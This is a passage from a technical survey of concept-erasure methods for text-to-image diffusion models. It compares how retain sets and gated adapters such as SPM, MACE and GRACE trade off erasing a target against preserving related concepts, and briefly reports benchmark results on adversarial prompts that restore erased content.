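The related bank gave the worst result of the four types tested. Its erasure was weaker than with no bank, although images of Tom Cruise still changed slightly less than with AdaVD. A random bank weakened both erasure and preservation compared with the disjoint bank, and a bank of unrelated concepts preserved other concepts especially poorly.

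The number of members mattered much less. With four to ten members, the CLIP score stayed between 16.4 and 17.3 and the FID between 5.7 and 6.5. The default of six gave the highest FID among these sizes, though the differences are too small to matter.

Upman and colleagues attribute the poor result to a bank that is too similar to the target and so also protects the features that make the target recognisable. The geometry supports this. If CARE protects the bank fully, the part of the target it can remove shrinks from 0.6 to 0.31 as the target's overlap with the bank rises from 0.8 to 0.95.

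This explains the weak erasure but not the damage to images of Tom Cruise. CARE can also overprotect when its shrinkage parameter $\gamma$ is too small. With $\gamma=0.1$ instead of 0.2, Bruce Lee was hardly erased (his CLIP score was 30.0), but the FID for Tom Cruise improved to 4.4. The related bank, in contrast, made both scores worse than the disjoint bank did.

A likely reason is that people close to Bruce Lee share different features with him than Tom Cruise does. For example, a bank of other martial-arts stars might protect the features they share with Lee but leave some of the features Cruise shares with him unprotected. Upman and colleagues don't say who is in each bank, so this is a guess.

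### How close is too close

The two ablations changed the set of protected concepts in different ways. In SPEED, Li and colleagues removed distant artists from a list that already contained the near ones. Shortening a list can only enlarge the part of the target that the edit is free to use, so their filter could not have made Van Gogh harder to erase. Upman and colleagues replaced one small bank with another, which can bring the protected space closer to the target. SPEED's result therefore shows that protecting distant concepts wastes dimensions, but not that the very nearest concepts are safe to include.

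"Related" also means different things in the two papers. SPEED keeps every artist with an above-average score, which may be a large and varied share of more than 1,700 names. In CARE's ablation, the related concepts are a handful chosen for their closeness to one man. The disjoint bank presumably also consists of people, since Upman and colleagues want a bank to capture what faces share without including the target's identity. If so, the best list in both papers comes from the target's own category.

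The methods also behave differently when a protected concept is too close to the one being erased. SPEED makes a larger weight change, at least while the ridge has little effect, and this mainly harms unprotected concepts. With CARE, the erasure itself is weaker.

A useful retain set probably contains concepts that share the target's general features but not its identity. The evidence that a retained concept can be too close to the target is thin, because it comes from one target, one test concept and a bank whose members are unknown. A better test, which none of these papers reports, would remove the few artists nearest to Van Gogh from SPEED's filtered list and check whether erasure improves while the other painters' styles are preserved less well.

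When adversarial preservation is used to erase nudity, its pool of candidate words to protect includes "naked", "sex" and "breast". Bui and colleagues found "naked" among the words that the erasure changes most, so the search probably protects a near-synonym of the target at times. Yet a detector found exposed body parts in 3.6% of the method's pictures for risky prompts, compared with 5.3% after ESD and 16.7% before any edit. A penalty on one mixture of words at a time may be too weak to preserve the target. A null-space constraint on "naked" would be much harder to overcome, so a list of protected words that is safe for one method may be too close to the target for another.

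## Whether concepts left off the list are protected

The meaning of a good preservation score depends on which concepts the researchers tested. If they tested concepts in the retain set, which is the list of concepts to protect, the score shows only that the method protects what is on the list. If they tested unlisted concepts that are similar to listed ones, the score shows that protection spreads to similar concepts. Only held-out concepts, which are neither on the list nor similar to anything on it, give evidence about everything else the model can draw.

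*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) says that evaluations increasingly report, among other results, whether the target's near neighbours are retained. But a near neighbour may be on the list. The table sorts the main tests described so far.

| Method | Test concepts | Retain set | Status of the test concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 100 celebrities | The same 100 celebrities | Listed |
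| OCE | Other celebrities | Includes the same celebrities | Listed |
| SPEED | Characters and painters | Filtered from 1,352 characters or 1,734 artists | Probably listed before filtering, unknown afterwards |
| Double Projections | Nine objects | Probably the same nine objects | Probably listed |
| TILDE with related prompts | Related characters | Characters proposed by a language model | Close, and some may be listed |
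| CARE | Characters, painters and celebrities | Six unnamed concepts | Probably close or held out |
| Adversarial preservation | Five Imagenette objects | 100 common English words | Mostly held out |
| UCE | Nine objects | None | Held out |
| UCE | MS-COCO captions | Up to 999 artists | Held out |

Several of these entries are uncertain. Upman and colleagues describe some of their test painters as held out, but they don't name the members of CARE's bank. For SPEED, characters as famous as Mickey Mouse should easily pass the page-view threshold for the starting list, but the filter may then drop them. AdaVD is missing from the table because it uses a gate and has no retain set.

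### Why protection can spread

A retain set protects more than its own entries. Let $c$ be a target of length one, and let $\hat c$ be the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the retained embeddings. After an edit without a ridge, either by UCE's least squares or under a null-space constraint, any embedding $x$ shifts by the intended change multiplied by

$$\frac{c\cdot x-\hat c\cdot x}{1-\|\hat c\|^2},$$

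provided that the target doesn't lie entirely in that space. The numerator is the overlap between $x$ and the target that the list does not account for. It is zero for any weighted sum of listed embeddings.

Few off-list concepts will be exact weighted sums, but partial coverage also helps. Suppose that any two painters' embeddings overlap by 0.6 because all painters share one general component. The only exception is an off-list painter who is a close relative of the target and overlaps with it by 0.8. The formula then gives these shifts, as fractions of the target's:

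| Painters on the list | Shift of an ordinary off-list painter | Shift of the close relative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Listing a hundred painters prevents nearly all the damage to the ordinary painter because together they cover the general component. The painter closely related to the target still moves half as far as the target does, because no listed painter has the features that only those two share. The example is more regular than real embeddings, but it shows how a list can protect most of a category and still fail to protect the member most at risk.

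Some experiments suggest that protecting listed concepts can also help preserve concepts left off the list. When Bui and colleagues erased "garbage truck", protecting "road" helped preserve other concepts too. In *TILDE*, general retained prompts helped preserve concepts related to Pikachu. CARE's bank also helped preserve Tom Cruise, which is evidence of transfer if he was not in the bank. However, SuPLoRA protects broad categories better than their individual members, which shows a limit to this effect.

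### Why protection can move the damage elsewhere

A list can also harm a concept that erasure alone would have left unchanged, such as $q=(0,1)$ in the two-dimensional example. With the target at $(1,0)$, the listed concept $p$ at $(0.8,0.6)$ and a ridge of 0.1, the three kinds of edit produce these shifts, as fractions of the intended target change:

| Edit | Target | Listed concept $p$ | Off-list concept $q$ |
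|---|---|---|---|
| No preservation | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Penalty, equal weights | 0.81 | 0.14 | −0.84 |
| Hard constraint | 0.78 | 0 | −1.04 |

Because of the minus sign, $q$ moves in the opposite direction, away from the anchor. The negative second component that protects $p$ acts fully on $q$. With either form of preservation, $q$ moves farther than the target.

The two-dimensional example greatly exaggerates this effect. Once $p$ is on the list, only one free direction remains, so every concept that isn't a multiple of $p$ has some component along it. In 768 dimensions, a list of 100 concepts leaves most directions free, and the edit for a single target uses just one of them. A random embedding's component along that direction is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 4%, of its length. If the target's overlap with the protected space is 0.8, the random embedding would typically shift by about 0.06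 of the target's change, compared with 1.33 for $q$ when there is no ridge.

This advantage is smaller for concepts that resemble the target or the listed concepts, because their directions are not random. It also shrinks as the number of targets grows. An edit for 100 targets can use 100 directions, which together account for about 36% of a random embedding's length.

SPEED's results on everyday captions fit this account. Li and colleagues measured an FID on captions of 30.0 after erasing ten celebrities, 39.2 after fifty and 45.0 after a hundred. The retain set contained celebrities, so the captions were off the list. The CLIP score hardly changed (26.5 before erasure and 26.2 after a hundred), which suggests that the pictures changed but still matched their captions. MACE protects caption embeddings by default, yet its FID was somewhat higher at each step, rising from 37.3 to 50.4. Listing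 general captions therefore doesn't guarantee that pictures generated from captions stay the same.

### Seven further ImageNet classes

Zhang and colleagues erased "cassette player" from FLUX and measured accuracy on seven ImageNet classes outside their usual ten objects, which looks more like a held-out test.

| Class | Unedited model | After UCE | After Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 85% | 79% | 84% |
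| Airliner | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Beer bottle | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| Coffee mug | 71% | 66% | 70% |
| Loudspeaker | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mountain bike | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Volleyball | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| Mean | 82.9% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

The mean loss is 4.4 points for UCE and 0.4 for Double Projections. Without volleyball, UCE's mean loss would be 3.0 points. All the class figures are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 pictures per class, so differences of one or two points mean little.

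Zhang and colleagues probably added all seven of these classes to the retain set rather than holding them out, although they say so clearly only for the loudspeaker. They call the classes general and unrelated, but explain that they included the loudspeaker so that the matrix of preserved embeddings would contain a near neighbour of the target. They also chose the seven partly to avoid redundancy among the preserved concepts.

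If so, the test compares a penalty with a hard constraint on listed concepts, as their main experiment probably does. Zhang and colleagues take the lack of damage to the loudspeaker as a sign that the features of a cassette player are specialised enough to remove separately. But if the loudspeaker was on the list, a simpler explanation for Double Projections is that the constraint prevented any change to the loudspeaker's embedding. Repeating the edit with the seven classes off the list would show how far the protection extends to unlisted concepts.

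### The Side Effects study

Two independent groups tested existing methods on concepts that the methods' designers had not chosen. Saha and colleagues built their test from 79 everyday objects in MS-COCO. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car", which gave 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. When the target is "cup", all the cup prompts belong to the set to erase, and the prompts for the other 78 objects belong to the set to preserve. The CLIP classifier gave these accuracies on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

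| Method | Erased accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |

ESD has no preservation loss, but MACE, AdvUnlearn and SPM, which all use some form of preservation, score within two points of it. UCE scores 13 points higher. Saha and colleagues repeated the test for UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and retained accuracy stayed within one point of these figures.

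They used each method's default settings but do not state the retain sets. If those were also the defaults, MACE protected MS-COCO captions, which must often mention the objects in the test. Many of the test concepts would then have been close to those on MACE's list, which makes a loss of 37 points harder to excuse.

In their most detailed example, erasing "cup" reduced recognition of cups to between 8% and 10% with UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM. Recognition of wine glasses, a closely related concept, fell from 91% to 47% with UCE and to between 41% and 45% with the others. RECE erased cups slightly better than UCE but preserved wine glasses slightly less well.

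The average losses are much larger than in other tests of the same methods. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that UCE lowered the score for other objects by only 6.7 points. The prompts may explain part of the difference. All but one of the 64 prompts for each object include an attribute, so a model can fail on "wooden car" by drawing a car that isn't wooden. After "green broccoli" was erased, the models could no longer draw a green handbag, which suggests that some damage spreads through shared attributes. However, they also struggled to draw a red clock after "large bed" was erased, and those two phrases share no words.

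### EraseBench

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, studied concepts related to the target. Their benchmark, EraseBench, covers more than 100 concepts and four kinds of relation: objects that look alike (cat and lynx), painters with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same broader group (goldfish and guppy), and things people name in pairs (lock and key). A language model proposed the related concepts, and people checked that existing image generators could draw them.

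Amara and colleagues kept each method's default retain set and used the empty prompt wherever a method needed an anchor. They generated ten pictures for each of more than ten prompts per concept. These are CLIP accuracies for ten animals and fifteen painters as targets, with their relatives:

| Method | Target animals | Related animals | Target painters | Related painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
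| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |

Receler trains small added layers and uses an attention mask to limit where they act. UCE's good result for related animals partly reflects weak erasure, since it leaves the target recognisable in 42% of pictures. The comparison is fairer for painters, because UCE and MACE erase named painters about equally well, and UCE preserves related painters 12 points better. But MACE removes more of a painter's style when the prompt describes it without naming the painter (36.7% recognised, compared with 52.2% for UCE), so the two edits are not equally strong even here.

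AdvUnlearn's result shows that a list of general prompts can leave close relatives poorly protected. With its default retain set of MS-COCO prompts, it erases painters about as well as ESD, which has no retain set, but the share of pictures in which related painters are recognisable is 13 percentage points lower. Its adversarial training is a likely cause, because it also removes more of the described style (37.4% recognised, compared with 61.9% for ESD). The MS-COCO prompts did not protect related painters enough to offset this broader erasure.

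Erasing a concept can damage some related concepts and spare others. When UCE erased "goat", accuracy on sheep fell from 99% to 37%, but bighorn sheep stayed at 96%. With AdvUnlearn, sheep stayed at 95%, but ibex fell from 46% to 14%. The default list may explain this, since sheep are an MS-COCO object category and ibex are not. However, tigers are not a category either, and AdvUnlearn preserved them almost perfectly when it erased "cat". Erasure can also damage concepts that look nothing like the target. Erasing "lock" reduced accuracy on keys from 98% to 83% with UCE, 72% with AdvUnlearn and 50% with MACE.

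EraseBench and the Side Effects study report different results for concepts unrelated to the target. Amara and colleagues found that, with every method, hot-air balloons and houses remained recognisable in 100% of pictures after "cat", "goat" or "seal" was erased. Saha and colleagues found large average losses over a preserve set made up mostly of unrelated objects. A house is easy for CLIP to recognise and can change a great deal while still counting as a house. The two results are compatible if the edits damage details more often than they remove whole objects, but neither group tested this.

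Recognition tests also miss changes in image quality. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human judgements to score pictures for visible distortion, with higher scores for fewer flaws. After "cat" was erased, the score for related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE therefore caused slightly more distortion than the other two methods, despite its high overall accuracy on related animals. In a separate comparison, eleven people tended to prefer the unedited model's pictures of non-target concepts to UCE's.

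The average loss over ordinary prompts should be smaller than the losses on EraseBench, which tests the related concepts most at risk. Using the empty prompt instead of a closer anchor may also increase the damage. But the benchmark may miss some losses, because Amara and colleagues left out concepts that existing models struggled to draw, and Bui and colleagues found that such fragile concepts can suffer whichever concept is erased.

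### Adding the relatives to the list

Amara and colleagues tested whether listing related concepts protects them when "cat" is erased, adding animals such as the tiger and the panther to the retain set one at a time. A list of unrelated concepts (house, elephant and boat) did not prevent distortions in related animals. A list of similar animals improved the pictures, though they remained worse than before the erasure.

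Cats, the erased concept, began to reappear as the list of protected concepts grew, as expected from the geometry of an edit with a ridge term. Amara and colleagues show this only in example pictures and give no counts, so it is unclear how many related concepts a list can hold before the erased concept returns.

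## Adapters that switch on only for the target concept

Any prompt that leaves the gate closed produces the same image as the original model. The gate therefore only has to detect the target concept, and nobody has to predict which other prompts need protection, as they would when building a retain set.

Most gated methods place the gate on an adapter, which combines two separate ideas. Isolation means that each erasure has its own module beside the frozen weights, so an engineer can add or remove one without touching the rest. Gating means that the module acts only when the target is present. Isolation alone protects nothing, because for a module that adds $\Delta x$ to a layer's output,

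$$Wx+\Delta x=(W+\Delta)x .$$

An ungated module therefore changes every picture exactly as the same edit inside the weights would.

### SPM's one-dimensional adapter

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, combined the two ideas in SPM, short for "concept-SemiPermeable Membrane". They insert a pair of vectors into the linear and convolutional layers of the denoising network:

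$$y=Wx+(v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x)\,v_{\text{sig}} .$$

The number $v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x$ measures how strongly the erasure should apply to the input $x$, and $v_{\text{sig}}$ is the direction in which the output moves. The adapter has the same form as the simplest edit, $bc^{\top}$, except that both vectors are learned. Using two, four or eight dimensions instead of one hardly changed the results and brought no consistent benefit.

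Training uses the same kind of erasure loss as ESD, plus an anchoring loss that matches the original model's predictions for other concepts. SPM has no retain set. It samples points from the text encoder's embedding space, with probability

$$P(c)\propto\left(1-|\cos(c,c_t)|\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $c_t$ is the target. With $\alpha=1$, the default, a point with a similarity of 0.2 is eight times as likely to enter training as one with a similarity of 0.9. Lyu and colleagues chose this so that synonyms of the target would change along with it, but the rule also gives the target's neighbours the least protection.

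The gate works at generation time and multiplies each adapter's output by

$$\gamma(p)=\max(s_f,\,s_t).$$

Here $s_f$ is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the whole prompt and the target's name, and $s_t$ is the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt. The second term is for long prompts. "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", but it contains the whole name, so the gate opens fully.

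### Three prompts through one adapter

Suppose that a target prompt, a neighbour and an unrelated prompt give a layer the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.2,0.98)$. Erasure training alone might produce $v_{\text{reg}}=(1,0)$. Anchoring, which mostly samples distant concepts, might tilt it to $(1,-0.2)$. Let the gate values be 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The outputs then shift by these fractions of the intended change:

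| Prompt | Neither safeguard | Anchoring only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

SPM's gate scales the change in proportion to a concept's similarity to the target and never fully closes, so the neighbour still moves 41% as far as the target. AdaVD's gate is much steeper and would leave a neighbour at that similarity almost unchanged.

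### What the gate and the anchoring each contribute

Lyu and colleagues ran the same four combinations when they erased Mickey Mouse from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their CLIP scores are on a larger scale than most, and the unedited model's images of Mickey score 71.9.

| Safeguards | CLIP score for Mickey (lower is better) | Average FID, three other characters | FID, dogs | FID, legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
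| Neither | 45.7 | 107.7 | 37.8 | 60.6 |
| Anchoring only | 53.7 | 50.1 | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| Gate only | 54.1 | 40.8 | 17.7 | 28.3 |
| Both | 63.0 | 31.0 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The first row shows isolation without gating. Even pictures of legislators change a lot, although the original weights are intact. The gate alone lowers the average FID for Snoopy, SpongeBob and Pikachu by 62%, somewhat more than anchoring does.

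The safeguards appear to weaken erasure considerably. With both in place, Mickey's score falls by 8.9 points, compared with 26.3 without them, and CLIP classifies 13.5% of the pictures as the substitute concept rather than Mickey, compared with 78.9%. Lyu and colleagues say that Mickey is gone in either case, and that the lower scores without safeguards come from changes to the background. They show example pictures that support this, but don't report how many pictures still contain a recognisable Mickey.

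It is also puzzling that adding the gate raises Mickey's score by 8.4 points. Every test prompt names him, so $s_t=1$ and the gate should be fully open, which means adding it should make no difference to his pictures. One possible explanation is that each denoising step includes a second noise prediction, for a prompt that doesn't mention Mickey, and an ungated adapter changes that prediction too.

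Because the gate stays slightly open, the damage grows as adapters accumulate. With only Snoopy erased, the FID for legislators is 7.4. It rises to 16.0 when Lyu and colleagues add an adapter for Mickey, then to 20.7 when they also add one for SpongeBob. ESD does far worse on the same three tests, with FIDs of 55.2, 64.7 and 74.0.

### MACE trains separate modules and merges them

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a three-stage method, also trains one module per target, but the released model is a single set of weights with no gate.

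1. A closed-form edit cleans the words around the target. CLIP's encoder spreads information between tokens, so Stable Diffusion can still draw a puppy when the embedding of "puppy" gives way to that of the token that closes the prompt. The edit maps the keys and values of surrounding words to those the same words would have if the prompt named something generic instead. It uses the same least squares as UCE.
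2. For each target, the program generates eight pictures and marks the target's position in them with a segmentation model. It then trains a low-rank adapter for 50 steps to reduce the attention that the target's tokens receive there.
3. A second least-squares problem merges the adapters:

$$\min_{W^*}\ \sum_i\sum_{e\in E_i}\|W^*e-(W'+\Delta W_i)e\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\|W^*p_j-Wp_j\|^2 .$$

In the last formula, $W'$ is the matrix after the first stage, $\Delta W_i$ is the adapter for target $i$, $E_i$ holds the embeddings from prompts for that target, and the $p_j$ are embeddings to preserve. The merged matrix should behave like adapter $i$ on target $i$'s own embeddings and like the original matrix on the preserved ones. It is a linear substitute for a gate, and when the embeddings conflict it can meet these goals only approximately.

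The second stage trains mostly on late denoising steps. Early steps produce only the outline of a face, which could become anyone's, so changing those steps to erase Bill Clinton would also affect images of Bill Murray. Lu and colleagues tested the stages by erasing 100 celebrities and checking 100 others with a celebrity detector.

| Version | Erased accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
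| First stage only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Adapters combined by weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Adapters merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, trained mostly on late steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The weighted sum applies all the isolated adapters at once. Its weights add up to one, so with equal weights each adapter would act on its own target at 1% of its strength. Yet the sum removes almost every target and two thirds of the other celebrities, probably because each adapter suppresses faces in general as well as its target's face.

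Lu and colleagues also found that training only the value matrices for 50 steps reduced retained accuracy to 38.7%, whereas SPEED preserved other concepts best when it edited only the values. The results probably differ because MACE trains its adapters to reduce attention. A layer's values don't affect its own attention map, only those of later layers, so reducing attention through them may require large changes.

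Once the adapters are merged into the model, its owner can no longer switch off one erasure and keep the rest, or make an erasure's strength depend on the prompt. Adding or withdrawing a target requires solving the last stage again. However, the merged model takes no extra storage or generation time.

### Can a linear change spare every other concept?

In *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) object to ungated edits in general. They argue that changing only the cross-attention weights, which is equivalent to adding linear modules, may not preserve a diverse range of other concepts.

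The equivalence is exact, as the formula at the start of this section shows, and it covers fine-tuning, closed-form edits and ordinary low-rank adapters. Linearity causes the same problem here as it does for UCE and null-space edits. If the target is a weighted sum of concepts that should be preserved, as $(1,0)$ is of $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.8,-0.6)$, no linear edit can change the target and leave all of those concepts unchanged.

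A gated module computes $y=Wx+g(x)\,\Delta x$. Because the gate $g$ depends on the input, the constraint no longer applies. Both neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target. A gate that rises around a similarity of 0.93, as steeply as AdaVD's, would be about 0.000002 open for the neighbours and could be fully open for the target.

The argument is stronger when more concepts must be preserved. A linear edit can usually protect a few hundred listed names exactly, so the argument applies more to the varied embeddings of everything else a user might type. Even for those, a changed key or value may not visibly change the picture.

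Non-linearity is not sufficient either. A gate based on similarity will treat a neighbouring concept and an indirect description of the target alike if both are equally similar to the target's name. The argument also does not apply to SPM, because its gate multiplies a linear adapter by a number that depends on the prompt.

Lee and colleagues replace the linear module with a non-linear one called the Residual Attention Gate. They train it adversarially, alternating between training the module and training learnable text embeddings. Like AdvUnlearn's training against adversarial prompts, this should help the module detect the target in unfamiliar wordings. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a related method, GLoCE, which gates by position in the image.

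### GRACE measures the target in the activations

SPM's gate depends only on the prompt. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the gate from the network's features as the image forms. It first runs the original model on many prompts for the target and collects features from selected layers. For each layer, it then uses principal component analysis to find the $K$ directions along which these features vary most. The analysis gives more weight to prompts that CLIP rates closer to the target. The $K$ directions are the columns of $V$.

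At each denoising step, the program averages the layer's features over the picture to get a vector $\bar h$ with $C$ components. It then computes

$$E=\frac{\|V^{\top}\bar h\|}{\|\bar h\|},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40(E-\tau)}},\qquad \tau=\sqrt{K/C}+0.03 .$$

$E$, which Gong and colleagues call projection energy, is the share of the vector's length that lies in the target's subspace. The square root is the share expected for a random direction. With $K=16$ and $C=1{,}280$, the expected share is 0.11 and the threshold is 0.14. A second factor keeps the adapter almost inactive until a chosen denoising step.

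These settings leave the gate partly open for unrelated content. A feature with exactly the random share lies 0.03 below the threshold, so the gate is $1/(1+e^{1.2})=0.23$ open for any $K$ and $C$. The subspace also comes only from target prompts. It contains the directions in which pictures of the target differ from one another, such as lighting or pose, and these don't necessarily distinguish the target from other subjects. CARE's bank of retained concepts provides a contrast with other subjects, but GRACE's analysis has no equivalent.

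GRACE's adapters are small non-linear networks. Their training has two goals:

- *Match the rest of the prompt.* The program subtracts the target's direction from the prompt's CLIP embedding and trains the picture to match what remains. For a prompt that contains little besides the target's name, very little remains, so the goal is poorly defined.
- *Stay within the target's subspace.* A penalty discourages changes to the features outside $V$.

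Gong and colleagues removed one component at a time in a test on nudity.

| Version | Pictures with nudity | CLIP score for preserved concepts (higher is better) | FID for preserved concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRACE | 0.0% | 25.38 | 19.27 |
| Without the gate | 0.0% | 22.15 | 27.50 |
| Without the subspace penalty | 0.0% | 21.30 | 28.30 |
| Without relevance weights | 0.0% | 22.84 | 25.69 |

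The gate lowers the FID by 30%, slightly less than the subspace penalty does. It does not measurably weaken erasure, but every version removes all the nudity, so the test could not detect a small difference. The test also does not measure the effect on concepts close to the target.

In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gong and colleagues kept the gate in place and measured how erasing other characters changed pictures of Pikachu, a neighbouring concept. They erased Snoopy, then also Winnie the Pooh, then also Hello Kitty.

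| Method | FID for Pikachu, one target | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 32.4 | 40.8 | 44.3 |
| SPEED | 21.4 | 23.9 | 29.7 |
| GRACE | 19.7 | 21.5 | 23.7 |

All three methods reach similar CLIP scores for the erased characters. Damage grows most slowly with GRACE, perhaps because it weakens adapters whose subspaces overlap with those of other active adapters. However, Lyu and colleagues measured an FID of only 18.6 for Pikachu after SPM had erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so SPM's disadvantage may depend partly on the set-up.

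### Gaussian Core LoRA for broad concepts

A broad concept such as violence covers brawls, weapons and wounded people, and each may need a different correction. If half the prompts need the correction $(1,0)$ and the other half need $(0,1)$, the best single correction is $(0.5,0.5)$, which is wrong for both. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this mode averaging in *Gaussian Core LoRA*. Qinghui Gong is the lead author of both this paper and GRACE.

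Their method makes one adapter vary with the prompt.

1. It builds 1,000 prompts for the target from templates, and a language model writes a safe version of each.
2. It averages each target prompt's token embeddings, reduces the result to its main components $z$ and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the prompts as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A statistical criterion chooses the number of clusters: three for hate, five for violence.
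3. It trains a shared low-rank adapter so that each target prompt gives the original model's prediction for the safe version. A second loss preserves the predictions for the safe versions themselves.

The adapter changes a weight matrix by

$$\Delta W(z)=g(z)\,B\,C(z)\,A .$$

$A$ and $B$ are the same for every prompt. The small matrix $C(z)$, the core, depends on which clusters the prompt resembles and recombines the adapter's directions accordingly. The gate $g$ depends on the distance to the nearest cluster:

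$$r(z)=\min_k\frac{d_k(z)}{\tau_k},\qquad g(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-r(z))/0.2}} .$$

Here $d_k$ is the squared distance from the centre of cluster $k$, scaled by the cluster's spread in each direction, and $\tau_k$ is a cut-off that by default includes 95% of the cluster's training prompts. The gate's value is 0.99 at a cluster's centre, 0.5 at the cut-off and 0.007 at twice the cut-off. The adapter therefore runs at half strength or less on up to about one in twenty of the target's training prompts.

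Some direct evidence supports using several corrections. For each prompt, Gong and colleagues computed how training would change the adapter. For violence, these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.21 within a cluster and 0.06 between clusters. The clusters separate different kinds of correction, but the changes are only weakly similar even within a cluster.

The varying core improves erasure. For violent prompts, a classifier flagged 39.5% of the unedited model's pictures as unsafe, compared with 15.3% with an ordinary adapter and 5.5% with the full method. The evidence on the gate comes from varying its cut-off, also for violence.

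| Training prompts inside the cut-off | Unsafe pictures | FID on MS-COCO captions | CLIP score on MS-COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.8% | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| 95% | 5.5% | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| 97.5% | 5.3% | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| 100% | 5.5% | 24.1 | 25.3 |

A wider gate does more damage to ordinary pictures, as expected. It is hard to tell whether it also improves erasure, because each setting uses 400 pictures and the difference between 6.8% and 5.5% is only five pictures. The sweep doesn't show what would happen without a gate.

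The gate could also open for some harmless prompts. The main components come from target prompts alone, after subtracting their average. This subtraction may remove from $z$ whatever all the violent prompts share, so a harmless prompt with a similar scene and subject could land near the centre of a cluster. The loss on safe versions, which are exactly such prompts, should limit the damage when that happens.

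### Two ways a gate can fail

A gate can open for a prompt whose picture should stay unchanged. When Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey with SPM, pictures of Minnie deteriorated too. They ask whether an erasure should cover shared features such as the round black ears, and say there may be no agreed standard. SPM also changed pictures for prompts that named Mickey even when the original model had not drawn him. A gate based on activations could in principle stay closed in those cases.

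Names that share words are another risk for SPM. If the target's name is "Mickey Mouse" and each word is one token, "a mouse in a field" contains half the name and opens the gate at least halfway. However, in example pictures from Lyu and colleagues, erasing either of two concepts that share a word, such as Mickey Mouse and an ordinary mouse, mostly leaves the other intact.

The gate can also fail by staying closed when the prompt describes the target without naming it. For SPM, the token term $s_t$ then drops to zero, leaving only the overall similarity. Suppose "a white cartoon beagle asleep on a red doghouse" has a similarity of 0.5 to "Snoopy", while "Mickey" has the 0.65 reported in the AdaVD paper. Any threshold low enough to open the gate for the description also opens it for "Mickey".

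Nudity is a practical example of the problem, because many risky prompts only imply it. For this target, Lyu and colleagues trained SPM five times as long and set $\gamma$ to 2.0. Detections of exposed body parts then fell by 85.3%. If 2.0 was a fixed value, it replaced the gate, and if it was a multiplier, it also doubled the effect on unrelated prompts. When they moved the same adapter to models that other users had fine-tuned, with $\gamma$ at 1.0, some figures were still unclothed.

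Closed-form edits have a similar weakness. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that paraphrases consistently bypass them, and argues for representing the target by its activations instead of its name. GRACE's gate follows the same reasoning, but it can't act until the picture contains something to measure. Gong and colleagues found that acting earlier in denoising erases the target better but disturbs neighbouring concepts more.

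They also attacked the edited models, first with adversarial prompts and then with embeddings found by direct search.

| Method | Nudity, adversarial prompts | Nudity, searched embeddings | Ariana recognised, adversarial prompts | Ariana recognised, searched embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.5% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 89.5% |
| ESD (no gate) | 12.0% | 70.0% | 12.5% | 65.0% |
| SPM | 14.5% | 47.0% | 15.0% | 68.0% |
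| GRACE | 0.0% | 41.5% | 2.0% | 36.0% |

The embeddings found by search often restore the target with all three edits. ESD has no gate and does no better overall than SPM, so a closed gate can't be the only reason the target returns. The adapter can also be too weak even when the gate is open. In examples from Saha and colleagues, SPM failed to erase "horse" and "couch" from prompts that named them. The attention for those words scattered over the background, but it stayed concentrated with methods that succeeded.

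### Storage, speed and removal

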